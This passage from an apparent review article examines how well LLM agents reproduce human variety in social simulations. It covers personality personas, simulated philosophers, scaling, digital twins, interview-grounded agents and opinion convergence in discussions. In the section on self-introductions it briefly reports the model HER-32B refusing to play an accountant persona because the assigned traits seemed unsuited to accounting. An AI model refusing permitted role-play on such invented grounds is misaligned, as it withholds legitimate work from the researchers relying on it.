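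With a gap of 13.7 standard deviations, agents in the same group barely differ from one another. If "high" agents average 4.7 out of 5 on a trait and "low" agents average 1.3, the standard deviation within each group is only about 0.25. Similarly, in the simulated town, knowing where people work is almost enough to predict their opinion of the bus.

The researchers compare the models' gaps with ordinary differences between human groups, which usually have a d between 0.1 and 0.5, and note that psychologists call 2 "huge". But most human groups aren't chosen for having a high or low level of the trait. A fairer comparison would sort people into thirds by their extraversion scores and test them again later. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a d of about 2.4 on the second test. The models' gaps are still much larger than that.

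In the same imaginary retest, the rank correlation between people's original third and their new score would be only about 0.7. A model that scores above 0.9 therefore matches its labels more closely than people match their own earlier results. The trade-off between fidelity and realism is also partly built into the two measures, because with three equally common levels and bell-shaped scores, ρ can't exceed 0.9 unless d is at least about 4.8. So a developer who selects models for the highest ρ will get exaggerated personalities even if the models have no particular fault.

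A low ρ doesn't make a population humanlike either. MiniMax-M2-Her had a ρ of 0.41 and a d of 1.1, and its population was the least humanlike of all.

Extra training for role-play didn't help in the cases the researchers could compare. Training on literary characters cut Llama's coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and its effective options from 3.36 to 1.36. It also reduced Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. Coverage was lower still, at 0.38, in HER-32B, which approximates the next stage of training, reinforcement learning. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues found better at predicting human choices, was trained on records of real people in experiments. Fictional characters may be a poor substitute, since authors tend to give them strong and simple personalities.

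A model can be uniform on one task and varied on another. CoSER-Llama-8B, whose agents clustered most on the personality questionnaire, used 4.27 effective options when its agents judged 131 moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B used only 1.20, and all its agents gave the same answer on 17 of the dilemmas. A higher number isn't necessarily better, because the dilemmas had no human answers for comparison. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in these judgments. That may be due more to the prompt than to the models, because the prompt told the agents to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer".

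In their self-introductions, agents stated their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. These figures come from keyword searches, which miss indirect hints such as a mention of the neighbourhood where someone lives. Still, a reader would notice the mix of nationalities and genders but learn little about social class. HER-32B refused to play one accountant, partly on the grounds that high neuroticism and low agreeableness were a poor fit for a stable accounting career.

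All eight models are fairly small or specialised, and none is a leading commercial model.

### Philosophers and older adults

Shi and Haupt (2026) included commercial models in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They collected the survey answers of 277 professional philosophers to 100 philosophical questions, along with public profiles giving each philosopher's specialisms, interests and doctoral training. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each philosopher and accepted, rejected, or leaned toward or against each position.

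The philosophers' answers, scored from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), had an average variance of 0.062 per question. The models' variances ranged from 0.026 to 0.043, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. Shi and Haupt report a larger gap on their project page, 1.8 to 3.6 times, apparently because they coded the answers differently. Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher on ten questions.

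These ratios are rough for two other reasons. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, so it would tend to give identical answers for two philosophers with similar profiles. The real philosophers also answered only 19% of the questions, probably the ones they knew most about, while the models answered 36–70%.

The simulated philosophers varied too much between specialisms and too little within them, as in the bus example. In a full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the simulations, the average difference was 69 points.

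Shi and Haupt tried to correct this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 real answers. Training brought the strength of the relationships between questions closer to the human pattern. But the average variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers. The training rewarded the model for preferring each philosopher's actual answer over the opposite one, but did not reward a realistic spread of answers.

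Two other papers report much larger losses of variety. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that the variability of agents' responses was 20 to 300 times smaller than people's, although the sizes of the main effects in its experiments correlated with human ones at 0.915. In *From Blueprint to Reality*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that their agents' variability was one-twentieth of the human level.

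Ling and colleagues studied social capital (the networks, trust and habits of mutual help that make it easier for people to act together). They asked 20 older adults in China and 20 agents with similar backgrounds whether they would use a care platform that monitors health and detects falls. The eight versions of the question varied whether neighbours were close or distant, whether the platform came from a trusted health centre or an unknown company, and whether the community had a tradition of mutual help. Across these versions, the share of agents willing to use the platform correlated at 0.974 with the share of people willing to use it.

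The figure of one-twentieth can't be the variance of these answers. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, so populations with the same share have the same variance. If half the people are willing, their variance is 0.25. The agents' variance would be a twentieth of that only if about 1% or 99% of them were willing, and then the shares wouldn't match. Perhaps the researchers measured something else, such as how much an agent's answer changes when they ask again, but they give no calculation, so the figure shouldn't be used to estimate how much variety simulations lose.

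Ling and colleagues also report that their agents exaggerated class differences. When trust in the provider improved, 83% of richer agents and 17% of poorer agents switched to using the platform, compared with 67% of richer people and 33% of poorer people. This is the same exaggeration as among the philosophers, but with six people in each group, each difference between agents and people amounts to one person.

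### Whether larger models help

If simulations improved as models grew, researchers could simply wait. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested this in July 2026 with 85 models that shared the architecture of Qwen3 and learned from the same collection of web text. The models had between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters, and the computing used to train them ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The researchers fitted a line of the form

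log(loss) = α + β × log(compute)

where the loss measures how badly a model's probabilities fit what people answered or did, and β is negative if more computing helps.

The models got steadily better at all three prediction tasks as computing power increased. Computing power explained 85% of the variation in loss when the models predicted how different demographic groups answered the World Values Survey, 97% when they predicted choices in psychology experiments, and 88% when they predicted Americans' answers in 2019 from the same people's answers since 1986.

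Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 public base models with up to 70 billion parameters. General ability on standard benchmarks explained 60% of the variation in how well these models matched Canadians' opinions, but only 6% for Pakistanis and 8% for people in Myanmar. The relationship was usually stronger for countries whose cities appeared more often in the training text. Improving models' general ability may therefore do little to improve simulations of people who write less of the English-language web.

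The researchers are more optimistic about computing power itself. They measured the distance between simulated and real opinions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The best value for Myanmar was 0.48, and they estimate that about 83 times as much computing could bring it close to 0. That estimate assumes the divergence falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computing. If −0.25 is instead the slope β in the formula above, 83 times as much computing would only reduce the divergence to 0.16, and no amount would bring it to 0.

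Scaling up models isn't expected to help with at least a third of the psychology experiments. Several of these concern differences between individuals, such as how willing people are to take risks or wait for a reward. The researchers picked five of the experiments that scale helped least and trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on human data. On four of the five, the larger models still weren't significantly better than the smaller ones. Forecasts of people's later lives will also improve slowly. The best model was right 65% of the time, and raising that to 70% would take over a thousand times as much computing.

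These results apply to base models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Simulations usually run on an assistant model and take one answer per agent, and the evidence that larger models do better in that setting is much weaker. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, coverage fell from 0.80 to 0.64 and the gap between high and low trait levels grew from 4.2 to 13.7. GPT-5.1's simulated philosophers were no more varied than GPT-4o's. One explanation is that larger models contain more information about how people differ, but their later training keeps it from appearing in their answers. Binz and colleagues' finding that this training does more harm in newer models also supports this explanation.

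### What questionnaires can't show

A persona description that includes "extraversion: high" practically contains the answer to a question about being outgoing, so an agent can do well on a personality questionnaire by rephrasing its prompt. To find out whether the agent behaves like an extravert, a researcher has to give it a task.

*Imperfectly Imperfect* makes this comparison for cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and check one's first thought. One test question asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole has no dirt in it. Such wrong answers are called lures, and a simulated population that never gives them isn't realistic, even if its answers are correct.

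The researchers gave 473 British and American adults two four-question tests of this kind, along with questionnaires about their personality and how much they enjoy thinking. Participants also wrote what they would do in two situations, one involving a restaurant booking and the other a medicine. Agents then did the same tasks. Their personas were based on the human sample and specified the level of every trait, including cognitive reflection on a scale from 0 to 4.

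On the questionnaires, the traits in the prompts explained 74–96% of the variance in the agents' scores, and the spread of scores was fairly close to people's. On the tests, however, every agent in four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all eight questions correctly, including those whose personas had the lowest level of reflection. Agents in runs with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave some of the tempting wrong answers. But on the newer test, which fewer of the participants had seen before, 49–82% of the agents in these runs got full marks, compared with 8% of people.

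Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people. On the older test, its average score was not detectably different from theirs, and its agents gave lure answers at the same rate (33.3%) after an adjustment for people who already knew the questions. The variance of its scores was no smaller than people's. But only 20% of its agents got two or three questions right, compared with 73% of people, because most of the others got either everything or almost nothing right. A researcher who checked only the average and the variance could easily have missed this difference.

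The agents were also too consistent. People's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.36, since someone who falls for one trick question may see through the next. In the three runs where the agents' scores varied at all, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97. The models seem to have treated the reflection level as a general rule about whether to answer correctly.

The researchers looked for 15 kinds of behaviour in the written decisions, such as consulting an official source or appealing to fairness. In every run, agents showed between 8 and 11 of these behaviours more often than people did, by at least 20 percentage points, and they never fell far short on a behaviour that was common among people. In six of the seven runs, nearly every response expressed worry about the medicine. Agents also consulted regulators and official guidance far more often than people did. This may be an assistant's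 habit of recommending reliable sources whatever persona it is given, but agents with higher reflection levels did it more, so the personas had some effect.

That effect was sometimes the opposite of the one seen in people. More reflective people were more likely to ask friends or family about the medicine, but in five of the seven runs a higher reflection level made agents less likely to ask. The models may have been following a stereotype in which careful thinkers rely on official sources and work things out alone. This mismatch did not appear in the agents' questionnaire answers, which matched people's well.

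## Experiments that give each agent its own context

The description "fisherman, 61, conservative" fits many people, and a model given only that has no information about what sets one of them apart. Researchers have therefore tried giving the model more detail about each agent, from four labels to fifteen years of survey answers. In the experiments below, the agents answer questions without interacting with each other.

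The context given to each agent can be real or invented. *Real context*, such as an interview with a fisherman, comes from the person the agent represents. *Invented context*, such as a childhood written for a fictional fisherman, comes from a researcher or a model. Either kind can make agents differ from one another, but only real context lets a researcher check whether each agent differs from the others in the same ways as the person it represents.

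### Labels and audience segments

Many simulations give each agent only a few labels. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) tested such labels by making 24 personas from every combination of two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personalities (analytical, empathetic and pragmatic). They gave each persona to 50 agents, all running on Qwen3-VL 8B, a small model that can interpret images. The 1,200 agents rated 50 photographs of urban scenes on a five-step scale from negative to positive. The researchers compared these ratings with those of human annotators and of the same model without a persona.

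Agents with the same persona nearly always agreed. In the median case, 98% of them gave a photograph the same rating. But average ratings differed little between personas. On a scale from −2 to 2, low-income personas averaged −0.32 and high-income ones −0.04. Conservative and progressive personas differed by only 0.10, and male and female personas didn't differ at all. Persona explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, partly because most of the variation came from differences between the photographs, such as whether they showed rubble or a park.

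The personas also made the ratings less accurate. The most common rating among 1,200 varied agents should be close to the majority view of human annotators, even if no single persona's rating is. On the five-step scale, it had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.31, while the model without a persona scored 0.43 from five runs per photograph. Only 36 photographs had a clear enough human majority for this test, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Agents with personas chose one of the two extreme ratings 78% of the time, compared with 35% for people and about 65% for the model without a persona. Their ratings were therefore too spread out, even though the agents hardly disagreed with each other.

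Labels such as gender may fail because they have little to do with the question. Audience segmentation, a technique from marketing and communication research, instead groups people by characteristics that matter for the topic. In *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, Qin, Li and Cheng (2026) used a standard four-question quiz about climate change to sort 594 American survey respondents into six groups, from "alarmed" to "dismissive". They then gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B six kinds of persona and asked the models to rate how pleasant, favourable and positive climate change seemed, on scales from 1 to 7.

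The table gives averages over the two models. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' answers and people's. The last column measures how much, and how far, one group's answers would have to shift to match another's.

| Information in the persona | Mismatch | Standard deviation within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 0 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
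| Demographics only | 4.65 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 15 facts chosen from theory | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Demographics and 59 such facts | 2.76 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 15 facts chosen by machine learning | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 15-question climate quiz | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 4-question climate quiz | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Demographics alone produced almost no variety within groups. Fifteen relevant facts helped a great deal, but 59 were worse than 15 on all three measures. Exact agreement with people's answers showed little of the extra facts' effect, at 52% with demographics and about 56% with either 15 or 59 facts.

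Two of the better results are less impressive than they look. The distance of 0.18 for the facts chosen by machine learning is almost exactly right only because it averages 0.11 for Llama and 0.25 for Mixtral, neither of which is close. The four-question quiz also defined the groups, so an agent's answers practically identify its group. Agents in the same group therefore have very similar prompts, which may be why Llama's standard deviation within groups was only 0.47 in the quiz condition.

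### Invented lives

Researchers who have no real people to interview can still go beyond a list of facts by having a model invent life stories. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduced a method for this called Anthology. The researchers give a base model, one without assistant training, an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself", and the model continues it with a first-person life story. They collect many stories and choose a set whose supposed authors resemble the people in a real survey.

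A life story rarely mentions its author's income bracket, so the researchers ask a model to estimate each trait from the story. They then score how well each story suits each survey respondent:

score = P(first trait matches) × P(second trait matches) × …

If a story suggests an 80% chance that its author is in his sixties and a 50% chance that he has a low income, its score for a low-income respondent in his sixties is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The program can give each respondent their own highest-scoring story, even if several respondents share it, or give each a different story and maximize the total score. Sharing improves the demographic match but probably reduces variety, because agents with the same story tend to answer alike.

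In the doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, which covers this work, Kang (2026) argues that many simulation failures come from asking an assistant model to play a person. Binz and colleagues' comparison of base models with models given further training fits this argument. Kang also reports that agents given Anthology's stories matched the spread of opinions in Pew Research Center surveys more closely than agents given earlier kinds of persona, including for under-represented groups.

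A single request produces rather short stories. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) therefore has the base model answer a series of interview questions, while a second model rejects answers that don't fit the rest of the story. According to Kang, the resulting agents, like American partisans, exaggerated how badly the other side thinks of them. *Anamnesis* (2026) makes the method available as a platform. Its base models answer questions from the American Voices Project, an interview study of life in the United States.

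Invented detail can also make a population less realistic. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), a NeurIPS position paper, reports that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of each persona. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, one type of generated persona produced a Democratic sweep of the country. This is probably because a model fills gaps in a persona with its own assumptions, which the agent then treats as facts about itself. If a model makes most of its fishermen keen environmentalists, for example, giving them longer biographies will strengthen the error.

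The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because both the model and the way it writes a story matter. But even good invented stories will usually miss the experiences behind a real person's views. A real fisherman might oppose a new harbour fee because his brother lost a boat because of a similar one. A story matched to the fisherman by age and income won't include the brother, except by coincidence. The simulated village may still contain the right number of opponents, but they won't be the same people as in the real village.

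### Two-hour interviews

Park, who led the Smallville study, has also run the largest experiment with real interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI system interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours, asking the American Voices Project's questions and its own follow-ups. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

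The original version of the paper used GPT-4o. In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each participant using five different sets of information. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, agents with only demographics gave the same answer as their person 60.4% of the time, barely better than giving everyone the most common answer (59.3%). A paragraph that participants had written about themselves was no better (59.7%), so real context doesn't help if there is too little of it. Accuracy rose to 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the person's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both. Participants themselves repeated their answers from two weeks earlier 79.5% of the time.

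The agents' answers also varied more when the agents had more context. Their standard deviation was 70% of people's with demographics, 84% with interviews and 87% with interviews and surveys, so the variance rose from about half of the human level to about three quarters. The agents' opinions were still too closely related to one another. The average strength of the correlation between two questions was 0.36 with demographics and 0.21 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.12 among people.

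Much of the added variety made agents answer more like the particular people they simulated. Agents given demographics gave the same answer as a generic agent, which had no information about anybody, 75% of the time and the same answer as the person they simulated 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they matched the generic agent 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

The GPT-4o results show that standard deviation alone can mislead. The extra information raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about as much as it raised Opus's, but the standard deviation of GPT-4o's agents was already 94% of people's with demographics alone, and it was 91% with interviews and surveys. The agents with demographics alone still hadn't captured how people differ. When the researchers ran the GPT-4o interview agents twice, the answers matched only 79% of the time, so part of the spread was random variation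 in each agent's answers. The Opus agents were much more consistent. Judging by standard deviation alone would favour GPT-4o with demographics, although GPT-4o was less accurate than Opus with every kind of information.

Real context still improved accuracy after training. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% accuracy with interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% with demographics.

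Adding interviews and surveys made the agents more accurate on the personality questionnaire but not in the games. On the questionnaire's five-point scale, the average error fell from 0.65 with demographics to 0.47 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.30 when people repeated the test. In the games, the average error was 0.27 of the possible range with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given 0.28. What someone says about generosity in an interview may not predict how much money they will give away.

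### Digital twins

An agent that uses detailed data to imitate one real person is often called a digital twin. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building such twins, contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. The questions took about 145 minutes and covered demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave 1,784 of these people 19 new studies. The journal *Science Advances* published the work in 2026. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 played each participant with the full set of answers, with 14 demographic facts, or with no personal information at all. The researchers measured accuracy as

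accuracy = 1 − (average difference between twin and person) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The study also measured the correlation between twins and people for each outcome, which shows whether people who scored high had twins that scored high.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
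| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins more than 500 answers made them no more accurate than giving them demographics; the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The correlation improved to 0.197, but at that level the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the one GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information (a difference of 0.175 of the range) than to the answer of the person it represented (0.252).

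Twins can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate, because accuracy measures how far each twin's answer is from the person's, while correlation depends on whether the twins' answers follow the same order as the people's. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4. Twins with only demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person gave the higher rating.

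The twins' low correlation with people is partly due to the data. Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical method on the same profiles, along with up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no answers to that question, yet they did as well as the method did with about 180 people's answers. This makes them useful to a researcher who wants a rough idea of who will score higher than whom before running a study.

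Park and colleagues found much larger benefits from real context than Peng and colleagues did, and the questions they asked are probably the main reason. The General Social Survey asks about abortion in seven different circumstances, for example, and an agent predicting one answer could usually see some of the others. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that the profiles often didn't cover. The extra information also didn't help in Park and colleagues' games, which were unlike anything in the agents' context. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, since the extra information helped GPT-4o almost as much as Opus 5.5 in Park and colleagues' experiment, while Peng and colleagues got modest results from several models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Interviews don't explain it either, since survey answers alone worked equally well.

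### Why a high score can hide lost variance

Both projects first reported much more impressive numbers. In the original version of the interview study, the agents' accuracy on the General Social Survey was 85% of people's own consistency. The first test of Twin-2K-500 gave 88%. Both figures are normalised:

normalised accuracy = (how often the agent matches the person) / (how often the person matches their own earlier answer)

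Adjusting for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but it also raises the score of an agent that has no information about the person it simulates. Suppose 14 of the 20 villagers want a later bus, and people repeat their earlier answers 80% of the time. If all 20 agents want the later bus, they are right 70% of the time and get a normalised score of 70/80, or 87.5%. Yet their answers have zero variance, compared with 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, for the villagers' answers.

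The same thing happens with real data. In the revised interview study, giving everyone the most common answer yields a normalised accuracy of 75% (59.3/79.5), while the agents given interviews and surveys score 92%. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency the agents close. Agents given demographics close about 5% of it, and those given interviews and surveys close about 67%.

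An extreme case in the GPT-4o results is the question of whether a police officer may hit a citizen who has used abusive language. The agents matched people's answers 94% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 100%, but the correlation between agents' and people's answers was −0.01. Nearly everyone gives the same answer to this question, so the agents could reach 100% without predicting who would disagree.

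Correlations can mislead in a similar way. Peng and colleagues point out that the original interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while their study calculates them across people for each question. Agents can score well on the first measure by reproducing common patterns, such as greater confidence in scientists than in Congress, even if they all give the same answers. Researchers need both the correlation across people and the standard deviation to tell whether agents differ from one another as people do.

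### Fifteen years of life events

An interview records how someone sees their life at one moment, whereas some surveys follow the same people for years. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such a survey to build agents with a system called LifeMem. They wanted to correct identity essentialism, their term for when a model treats a group's average tendencies as traits of every member.

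They first demonstrated the problem with 2,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Llama 3.1 8B played each respondent from a static profile, a fixed list of facts such as age, country, job and income. The researchers divided the respondents into three groups by social and economic position and calculated a silhouette score, which shows how cleanly the groups separate. For each person, let a be the average distance between their answers and those of their own group, and b the average distance to the nearest other group. Then

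silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The score is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and about 0 if they overlap. It averaged −0.02 for people, whose answers were no closer to their own group's than to another's. The agents scored 0.19, so their answers were typically about a fifth closer to their own group's than to another's. A person's social position is a weak predictor of their answers as a whole, and the model exaggerated the connection.

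LifeMem's own test used 100 people who had taken part in all fifteen waves of Understanding Society, a British household survey. The researchers turned each person's answers about life events into short statements addressed to the agent, and kept the questions they wanted to predict out of its memory. When the agent has to answer a question, the program scores each stored event:

score = similarity to the question × e^(−0.105 × number of waves ago)

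An event therefore loses about 10% of its score with each wave, and the five highest-scoring events go into the prompt.

Each agent has a second kind of memory, a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra numbers that modifies the model's behaviour while the model itself stays fixed. At the start the adapters have no effect, so all the agents behave like the original model. After each wave, the program trains each agent's adapter on that person's new events, along with four older ones so that it doesn't lose what it learned earlier. Each agent therefore ends up with a slightly different model.

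To see how much variety this restored, Wang and colleagues measured how much two people in the same group usually differ in their answers, did the same for the agents, and calculated the gap between the two results. A smaller gap is better because it means the agents' variety is closer to that of real people.

| Information given to the agent | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
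| None | 0.556 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| Static profile | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Model-written backstory | 0.354 | 0.327 | 0.318 |
| Random events | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| Five relevant events | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.267 |
| LifeMem | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.252 |

LifeMem reduced the gap left by static profiles by 25% to 37%. The top row can be used to estimate how much the agents varied. Agents without any information all received the same prompt, under settings that make a model repeat its answer, so they shouldn't have differed at all. Their gap of about 0.56 must then roughly equal the variety among people. On that basis, agents with static profiles had about 31–38% of the human variety within groups, and LifeMem's agents had 48–60%.

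Some of the improvement didn't depend on giving agents the right person's history. The random events, which were a control for whether a person's own history matters and so presumably came from other people, still produced more than half the improvement that five relevant events did, and more than a model-written backstory did. Adding almost any distinctive material to the prompts seems to make agents more varied. The rest of the improvement from relevant events is better evidence that real histories help.

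LifeMem brought the overall distribution of answers closer to people's with all three models. With Llama, for example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 7.2 with static profiles to 3.5. But none of the study's measures shows whether each agent gave the same answers as the person it was based on, so some of the new variety could belong to the wrong agents. Wang and colleagues also show that the adapters drifted apart over the fifteen waves, but training on different texts would cause that whether or not the agents became more realistic. They did not calculate silhouette scores for LifeMem, so it isn't known how far it corrects the exaggerated separation between social groups. People who answer a survey fifteen times may also lead unusually settled lives.

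### The price of real context

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, or about $63,000 in all. A shorter interview might be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when they deleted a random 80% of each transcript. However, a random fifth of a two-hour interview still touches on many subjects, which a 24-minute interview might not. Accuracy fell even less, to 68.7%, when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, so what people said about their lives mattered more than how they said it. Samples of a person's writing helped more than a description for Pagan and colleagues' simulated social media users, but those users were meant to sound human.

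Twins have to be good enough to justify this expense. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a follow-up study with the Twin-2K-500 data, makes this point and notes that its own efficiency estimates leave out the cost of collecting the profiles. By a standard statistical result, twins whose answers have a correlation of r with people's can reduce the variance of an estimate of people's average answer by at most r². With Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.197, the reduction is at most about 4%, so 100 people plus twins would at best give an estimate about as precise as 104 people alone.

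Using twins instead of people is riskier still. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer typically differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations. The average of n randomly chosen people is typically off by about 0.8/√n standard deviations, so asking five people would have been about as accurate.

The risk to privacy is harder to quantify. A two-hour life story can identify someone even without a name, and the American Voices Project's questions cover matters such as arrests in the family. An accurate digital twin could also answer questions that the person never agreed to answer. Park and colleagues have not released the interviews or the agents built from them, and Wang and colleagues withhold their adapters because these may have memorised personal information. This caution is sensible, but it makes the results harder to check. That matters especially for the interview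 study, because four of its authors have a stake in Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

Researchers also have to make sure that the context doesn't give away the answers. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. They estimate that the interviews still directly state the answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and provide a basis for inferring the answers to about 40%. If agents given only demographics would have answered 60% of the directly stated questions correctly, copying answers from the transcript could account for about four of the nine points that interviews added. Inference is more valuable, as when an agent works out that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

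The answers may also be in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. Their twins showed a strong effect in a famous version of the experiment but none in a new version. The twins may therefore have reproduced the published result rather than the behaviour of the people they represented. New questions are the best protection against both kinds of leakage, but real context has helped least on such questions.

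| Experiment | Context and comparison | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Silva and colleagues | Invented: four labels, compared with none | Lower (F1 of 0.31 against 0.43) | Persona explains under 1% of variation |
| Qin and colleagues | Real: 15 theory-based facts, compared with demographics | 52% to 56% | Standard deviation within groups 0.24 to 0.64 (people: 1.19) |
| Kang | Invented: life stories, compared with earlier personas | No real individuals to match | Closer to the spread of opinion in Pew surveys |
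| Park and colleagues | Real: interviews and surveys, compared with demographics | 60.4% to 72.8% | Standard deviation 70% to 87% of people's |
| Peng and colleagues | Real: over 500 answers, compared with demographics | 0.746 to 0.748; correlation 0.145 to 0.197 | Below people's on 154 of 164 outcomes |
| Wang and colleagues | Real: fifteen waves of life events, compared with static profiles | Not measured for individuals | Gap in variety within groups falls by 25–37% |

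## Experiments with agents that interact

Survey agents answer alone, but the residents of a simulated village also talk to each other. Suppose the fisherman wants an earlier bus, the hotel worker wants a later one, and they chat at the harbour every morning for a month. Afterwards they may still disagree, or they may both recommend the same sensible compromise. Researchers want to know whether agents' initial differences persist through such conversations, and whether talking can create new ones.

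### How conversation changes an agent

Conversation changes only the agents' prompts, not the underlying language model. When an agent playing a hotel worker speaks to one playing a fisherman, the program adds her words to his prompt, then adds his reply to hers. His persona stays the same length while the record of the conversation grows. After twenty remarks of 50 words each, a 100-word persona makes up only 9% of the prompt. A model that tends to agree with its prompt will write a slightly more agreeable reply each time, and that reply becomes part of the next speaker's prompt. This is probably how Smallville's agents came to share each other's interests.

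Small concessions add up quickly. If every agent moves 10% of the way toward the group's average in each round, the standard deviation of their opinions after t rounds is 0.9^t times what it was, or about 12% of the original after twenty rounds. The result is different if agents keep giving some weight, a, to the opinion they started with:

new opinion = a × starting opinion + (1 − a) × group average

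The standard deviation then falls to *a* times its original value and stays there. With *a* = 0.3, the group keeps 30% of its spread however long the agents talk. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a more general version of this formula in 1990. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* found that their version described three of six language models better than the alternatives did. A population therefore stays varied only if its agents start with different opinions and their personal context makes them hold on to those opinions.

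### People and their twins in the same discussions

To judge whether agents converge too much, we need to know how much people converge. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected the complete discussions of 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements that divide Americans, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants first rated their agreement privately from 1 to 6 and explained their answer. In each of three rounds, they then wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes with a different member of their group. At the end, they privately rated their agreement again.

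The researchers built digital twins of participants from their demographics, first rating, explanation and first post. In the main test, the twins carried on the discussion among themselves. Without further training, the twins' opinions converged more than the participants' did.

An earlier version of the study gives more detail for 31 groups whose twins ran on GPT-4o-mini. Within groups, the spread of both private ratings and opinions in public posts fell significantly among the twins but not among the people. The twins' posts also drifted toward endorsing the statements, most of which the researchers classed as false, while the people's posts didn't.

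The further someone's first partner was from their own opinion, the more they tended to move toward that partner, with a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.53 for twins. Both figures probably exaggerate influence, because anyone whose first answer happens to be extreme will tend to give a more moderate one later, whoever they talk to. Still, people's groups kept their spread even though their members moved toward each other, so people weren't simply more stubborn than the twins.

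Something must have been restoring the differences between people. If everyone moves 20% of the way toward the group's average, the variance falls to 0.8², or 64% of its original value, so other changes of mind have to add back the lost 36% to keep it constant. People may change their minds because they remember a relevant experience during a chat or react against a partner they find annoying. A twin has little to draw on except its prompt and what the others have just said, which may be why its changes of mind mostly bring it closer to them.

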